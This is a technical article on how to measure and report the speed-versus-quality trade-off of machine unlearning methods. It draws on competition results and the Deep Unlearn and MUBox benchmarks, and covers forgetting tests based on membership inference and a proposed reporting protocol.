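Sources disagree about the time limit in the 2023 NeurIPS competition. Triantafillou and colleagues put it at roughly 20% of retraining time, but slides by Fabian Pedregosa, one of the organisers, give 10% of total training time. Each entry had eight hours to unlearn 512 models, or about 56 seconds per model. According to the slides, the winning team first fitted six epochs into the limit, then eight by using larger batches. The 20% figure is probably closer to what competitors faced, because the original model had trained for 30 epochs and six is a fifth of that.

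The competition gave no credit for finishing early, so the winners sensibly used the time they saved to train for longer. A method that needed 1% of retraining time would have had no scoring advantage for speed over one that needed 19%. Running times under such a limit therefore partly measure how much of the allowed time each team used.

In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared methods for removing the effects of manipulated data from graph neural networks. They limited each method to 25% of the original training time so that they could compare the methods on only two accuracies. They kept each method's best checkpoint, even if it came before the limit, and plotted average running times separately.

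Their limit guarantees a time saving of 75% against the original training, but not necessarily against retraining. On PubMed, a citation network, they manipulated 39% of the training nodes. If retraining time were proportional to the number of nodes left, a method that used all the time allowed to remove every manipulated node would save only 59% against retraining.

A time limit works well when it comes from a real deadline, as with the speed target in ERASE. An arbitrary limit, such as 20% of retraining time, can exclude a method that takes 21% but produces a much better model than any method that takes 19%.

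### Time to a quality target

The opposite approach is to fix a target quality and measure the time taken to reach it. Researchers evaluate the model at regular intervals during unlearning and record when it first meets the target, then do the same for retraining. This is the experimental counterpart of the theoretical complexity ratio, and it prevents a long training schedule from inflating the time saving.

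Khan reports only final results, but these show how much the best available time saving depends on how closely a model must match the retrained one. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, only A-CF and SCRUB come within two points of the retrained model on forget accuracy, test accuracy and attack score. A-CF is faster, so the best saving at that tolerance is 93.3%. With a tolerance of one point, only SCRUB qualifies and the best saving falls to 79.2%. With a tolerance of 0.8 points, no method qualifies.

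These savings could have been different if Khan had evaluated the models during training. A-CF or SCRUB might have met the target before its run ended. Retraining finished at 86.8% test accuracy, so it would probably have met an 85% target earlier, making the savings smaller.

Forgetting makes the target harder to define than in ordinary training. The forget accuracy has to fall to the retrained model's level and then stop, but a method can overshoot the acceptable range. Noise can also make a model meet the target at a single evaluation. Requiring it to meet the target at several evaluations in a row would reduce both problems. Methods that never reach the target should be reported as "not reached", because leaving them out would make the average saving look better.

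### Plotting speed against quality

A plot with running time on one axis and quality on the other shows the trade-off between them. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. There is no reason to choose a dominated method unless it has an advantage that the plot doesn't show.

The table gives the data for such a plot from Khan's experiment with a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The quality measure is the average distance from the retrained model in forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and attack score.

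| Method | Time (s) | Average gap (points) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-CF | 76 | 0.95 | None |
| Pruning | 234 | 2.50 | A-CF |
| SCRUB | 236 | 0.64 | None |
| Bad Distillation | 276 | 26.56 | A-CF, pruning, SCRUB |
| L1-sparsity | 348 | 1.33 | A-CF, SCRUB |
| Plain fine-tuning | 562 | 2.27 | A-CF, SCRUB, L1-sparsity |

Only A-CF and SCRUB remain. A-CF is 159 seconds faster, while SCRUB's average gap is 0.31 points smaller. The data can't establish that SCRUB's model is closer to the retrained one, because the 95% interval for A-CF's test accuracy alone extends 2.5 points either side of the mean.

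The plot's weakness is that its quality axis has to represent both forgetting and utility with one number. For class removal, if the plot showed time against the attack-score gap alone, SCRUB would be undominated because it has the smallest gap, even though its model is useless. Separate plots for forgetting and utility would avoid this.

### A single score

A composite score merges all three measures. Two of Khan's class-removal results illustrate how much the weights matter, with each measure expressed as a percentage. Time is the relative time reduction. Forgetting is 100% when the attack score is 50% and falls to zero when the attack is always right or always wrong. Utility is test accuracy as a percentage of the retrained model's, capped at 100%.

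| Method | Time | Forgetting | Utility | Score, equal weights | Score, 60% time, 20% each for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
| SCRUB | 78.9 | 99.8 | 17.2 | 65.3 | 70.7 |

With equal weights, plain fine-tuning wins easily. With 60% of the weight on time, SCRUB wins with a model that hardly works.

This can happen because a weighted average lets speed make up for lost accuracy. The competition's score makes this harder by multiplying the forgetting score by the unlearned model's retain and test accuracies, each divided by the retrained model's. SCRUB's two ratios are 0.153 and 0.172, so it would keep only 2.6% of its forgetting score. The competition entry with the best forgetting score, which had pruned 99% of the model's weights, also lost the most from this adjustment.

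When the scores are multiplied, readers still can't tell why the result is middling. Halving the forgetting score has the same effect as halving test accuracy, even though these are very different failures.

Weights also matter when researchers use a score only to choose settings. Kolipaka and colleagues tuned every method on the unweighted average of two accuracies, one for the classes that the manipulation affected and one for all other classes. On a network of computer science co-authors, their full method scored 79.3% on the affected classes and 82.3% on the rest, while a simpler version scored 67.2% and 86.6%. The full method has the higher average, but the simpler one would score higher if the affected classes had less than about 26% of the weight.

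### What two large benchmarks found

Deep Unlearn, the benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, reports speed separately from quality. They ranked 18 methods by how closely each matched the retrained model's accuracies, and again by how well each resisted a membership inference attack. They used nine combinations of dataset and model, with ten original models for each. Their main speed comparison covers only six of the top methods.

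Masked-Small-Gradients, the Kookmin entry from the competition, did best overall. It was in the top group for accuracy in eight of the nine combinations and for resistance to the attack in all nine. It was 3.3 to 7.6 times as fast as retraining, a time reduction of 70% to 87%. Convolution Transpose, which transposes some of the model's weights and then trains on the retain set, was the fastest of the six. On CIFAR-10 it was 17.5 times as fast as retraining, a time reduction of 94.3%.

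These times exclude tuning, for which Cadet and colleagues ran 300 trials per method in each combination. If every trial took as long as the final run, tuning Masked-Small-Gradients on CIFAR-10 would have taken about as long as 44 retraining runs. The tuning objective also did not include time, so faster settings with nearly the same quality may exist.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compares 23 methods, including retraining, using 11 measures. It too lists run time separately, along with the extra storage each method needs. Both benchmarks abbreviate run-time efficiency as "RTE", but Deep Unlearn defines it as retraining time divided by the method's run time, and MUBox defines it as the inverse. Masked-Small-Gradients has an RTE of 6.80 on CIFAR-10 in Deep Unlearn and 0.024 in MUBox. A reader who applied Deep Unlearn's definition to the MUBox figure would think the method was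 42 times slower than retraining, when it was 42 times faster.

The next table combines MUBox's running times with its accuracy results for forgetting 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. The first row shows the original model left unchanged, which is a useful baseline because it takes no time.

| Method | Relative time reduction | Test accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 100% | 93.2 | 100.0 |
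| Retraining | 0% | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| First-order update | 99.99% | 92.9 | 99.8 |
| Second-order update | 98.8% | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 97% | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Convolution Transpose | 97.8% | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Masked-Small-Gradients | 97.6% | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| PGU | 84% | 92.8 | 94.7 |

The second-order update left both accuracies practically unchanged. The model still had 100% accuracy on a class that the update was supposed to delete entirely. PGU, which restricts its updates to directions that should affect the retained data little, was the slowest unlearning method in the table. It was also the only one that forgot a substantial part of what retraining forgets without much loss of test accuracy.

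Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution Transpose, two of the best methods in Deep Unlearn, lost 9 and 27 points of test accuracy here but also ran much faster relative to retraining. This is probably because Li and colleagues used each method's original settings, which for these two came from a competition on estimating age from photographs of faces. The retraining schedules and forget sets also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. Still, it suggests that a speed-up from one paper and an accuracy from another may describe very different versions of the same method.

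SCRUB gives even stronger evidence of this. In MUBox, it removed a whole class almost perfectly, with 83.6% test accuracy against the retrained model's 84.2%, but accuracy on the forget set stayed at 100% when that set was chosen at random. Khan found the opposite on both tasks. Reporting that SCRUB saves 79% or 97% of retraining time therefore means little without the settings and the kind of forget set.

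Li and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures effectiveness, efficiency and utility. Their storage figures support this. Amnesiac Machine Learning took 39% of retraining time but needed 428 GB to store its training records, which a table of running times would not show.

### Can forgetting tests be trusted?

All these formats are reliable only if the forgetting column is accurate. If the test is weak, many methods will match the retrained model on it, and the fastest of them will look best. A method can change one feature of a model's outputs with very little training, so a test that measures only that feature favours methods that change only that feature.

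In MUBox, Bad Teacher (Khan's Bad Distillation) took 0.4% of retraining time to forget 1,000 images from one class. An attack based on the model's confidence then labelled every one of those images as unseen, but this did not show complete forgetting. The model still classified 99.6% of them correctly. The same attack labelled only 13.7% as unseen for the retrained model, which had never trained on them, so Bad Teacher had made the images stand out in a new way.

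The other attacks on the same models often give different results. One labelled all 1,000 images as unseen for the retrained model, but it did the same for the original model, which had trained on all of them. Another labels an image as unseen whenever the model misclassifies it, so its score is just 100% minus the forget accuracy and adds no new information.

A stronger test evaluates each example separately. Suppose models that never trained on a blurry photograph of a frog are 20% confident that it is a frog, while unlearned models are 60% confident. An attack that uses one confidence threshold for all images would probably miss the difference, because 60% is unremarkable for a photograph of a frog. An attack that compares the model's confidence with the 20% expected for this photograph would easily detect it.

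Triantafillou and colleagues built such a test for the competition:

1. Retrain many models without the forget set, and unlearn the forget set from many others.
2. For each forget example, collect every model's confidence in the correct label.
3. Try many rules for telling the retrained models from the unlearned ones, and keep the most successful.
4. Convert that rule's two error rates into an estimate of ε, the strength of the unlearning guarantee.

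If a and b are the two error rates, the estimate of ε is the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) ÷ b) and ln((1 − δ − b) ÷ a). A rule that is wrong half the time gives an ε of about zero, and one that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions gives ln 9, about 2.2. The forgetting score is the average of the points given to each forget example, and those points halve with each 0.5 increase in ε.

This test distinguished between methods that simpler tests could not tell apart. Several methods had similar gaps in forget accuracy but very different forgetting scores. Repeating the whole procedure also gives a confidence interval for the score.

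Its disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. The full version used 20 repetitions, each with 1,024 retrained and 1,024 original models, for a total of 20,480 training runs of each kind. Reusing the same 1,024 retrained and 1,024 original models in every repetition gave the same ranking of methods. The competition had used a version that needed even less computation, starting from a single original model, but it underestimated the winning entry.

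Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that if owners had to do this before every deletion, it would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Researchers could do it once per method, but owners could rely on the result only if it also held for their own data. When Triantafillou and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of handwritten characters, with the old settings or light tuning, only some of the top competition methods still beat the older ones.

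Even a strong attack can prove only that unlearning failed. Lubitzsch and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful attack is inconclusive because a better attacker might succeed, so they avoided membership inference attacks in ERASE and measured practical outcomes instead. Cadet and colleagues tested their best methods with a per-example attack that used 640 models. Masked-Small-Gradients and Convolution Transpose resisted it, but the researchers warn that future attacks might still expose weaknesses.

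The objection seems right about weak tests, but forgetting scores can still be useful. Researchers can report the result of the strongest attack they tried, with its interval, as a lower bound on how much information remains. They should be especially careful with very fast methods, which have the least time to change the model.

### A reporting protocol

Someone choosing a method needs to know how the experiment worked as well as what it found. The first table lists the set-up details a paper should report, using Khan's experiment with a random forget set as an example.

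| What to report | Khan's experiment |
|---|---|
| Model and data | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images |
| Forget set | 5,000 random images (r = 10%) |
| Retraining time | 1,132 ± 34 s |
| Retraining recipe | Test accuracy 86.8%; the paper omits the number of epochs but links to the settings |
| What the clock covers | The unlearning run, without tuning |
| Hardware and memory | One RTX 3070 with 8 GB; no figures for peak memory use |
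| Forgetting tests | Forget accuracy and a per-example attack |
| Curves over r and dataset size | None |

The second table gives results for three methods. Gaps are differences from the retrained model, in percentage points. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from Khan's intervals for the separate measurements, assuming the measurements are independent.

| What to report | Plain fine-tuning | SCRUB | A-CF |
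|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning time (s) | 561.8 ± 4.9 | 235.7 ± 1.6 | 76.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cost share | 49.6 ± 1.5% | 20.8 ± 0.6% | 6.7 ± 0.2% |
| Relative time reduction | 50.4 ± 1.5% | 79.2 ± 0.6% | 93.3 ± 0.2% |
| Speed-up factor | 2.02 ± 0.06 | 4.80 ± 0.15 | 14.9 ± 0.5 |
| Forget accuracy gap | +5.8 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Attack score gap | +2.0 ± 1.3 | +0.8 ± 0.7 | +1.4 ± 0.8 |
| Test accuracy gap | +1.3 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 2.6 |
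| Test accuracy gap, class removal | +0.8 ± 3.2 | −66.6 ± 7.2 | −3.3 ± 3.8 |
| Requests at break-even | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.9 |

Researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they will accept, and a method should pass only if the whole interval for its gap is within that limit. With the random forget set, A-CF's average gaps are all below two points, but its test accuracy could plausibly be 3.2 points below the retrained model's. It would therefore pass with a limit of 3.5 points but not with a limit of two. Plain fine-tuning would fail with either limit because it forgot too little.

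The break-even figures assume that the alternative is one retraining run for all the requests and that later deletions work as well as the first. Khan tested the second assumption with three successive deletions on CINIC-10. SCRUB's test accuracy fell from 73.5% to 18.6%, so on that dataset the model would need retraining because of its low accuracy before the total unlearning time reached the break-even point.

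Without the curves, readers also can't see how running time grows with the forget set. When Li and colleagues increased the forget set from 1,000 images to 5,000, most methods took only slightly longer. But L-CODEC, which selects the weights to change separately for each deleted example, took about five times as long. Even with 1,000 images, it had taken 8.2 times as long as retraining. Testing three or four values of r and two dataset sizes would be enough to reveal this kind of growth.

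Researchers should also report how they chose the forget set. In MUBox, the retrained model classified 93.1% of the forget set correctly when it consisted of the easiest images for the original model, but only 67.3% when it consisted of the hardest. Leaving the original model unchanged therefore gives a gap of 6.9 points with the easiest images and 32.7 with the hardest, so a small gap is much weaker evidence of unlearning when the images are easy.

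Random forget sets can misrepresent real requests, which may come mostly from one group of people or concern one topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, found that an existing Newton-step method lost more accuracy relative to retraining as deletions made the retained data less like the original data. A test with random deletions would not show this loss.

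Other researchers need the code and the duration of each run to check a reported time saving or recalculate it for their own workload. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found that 28 had published their code. Only 12 of those 28 included full instructions for running it.
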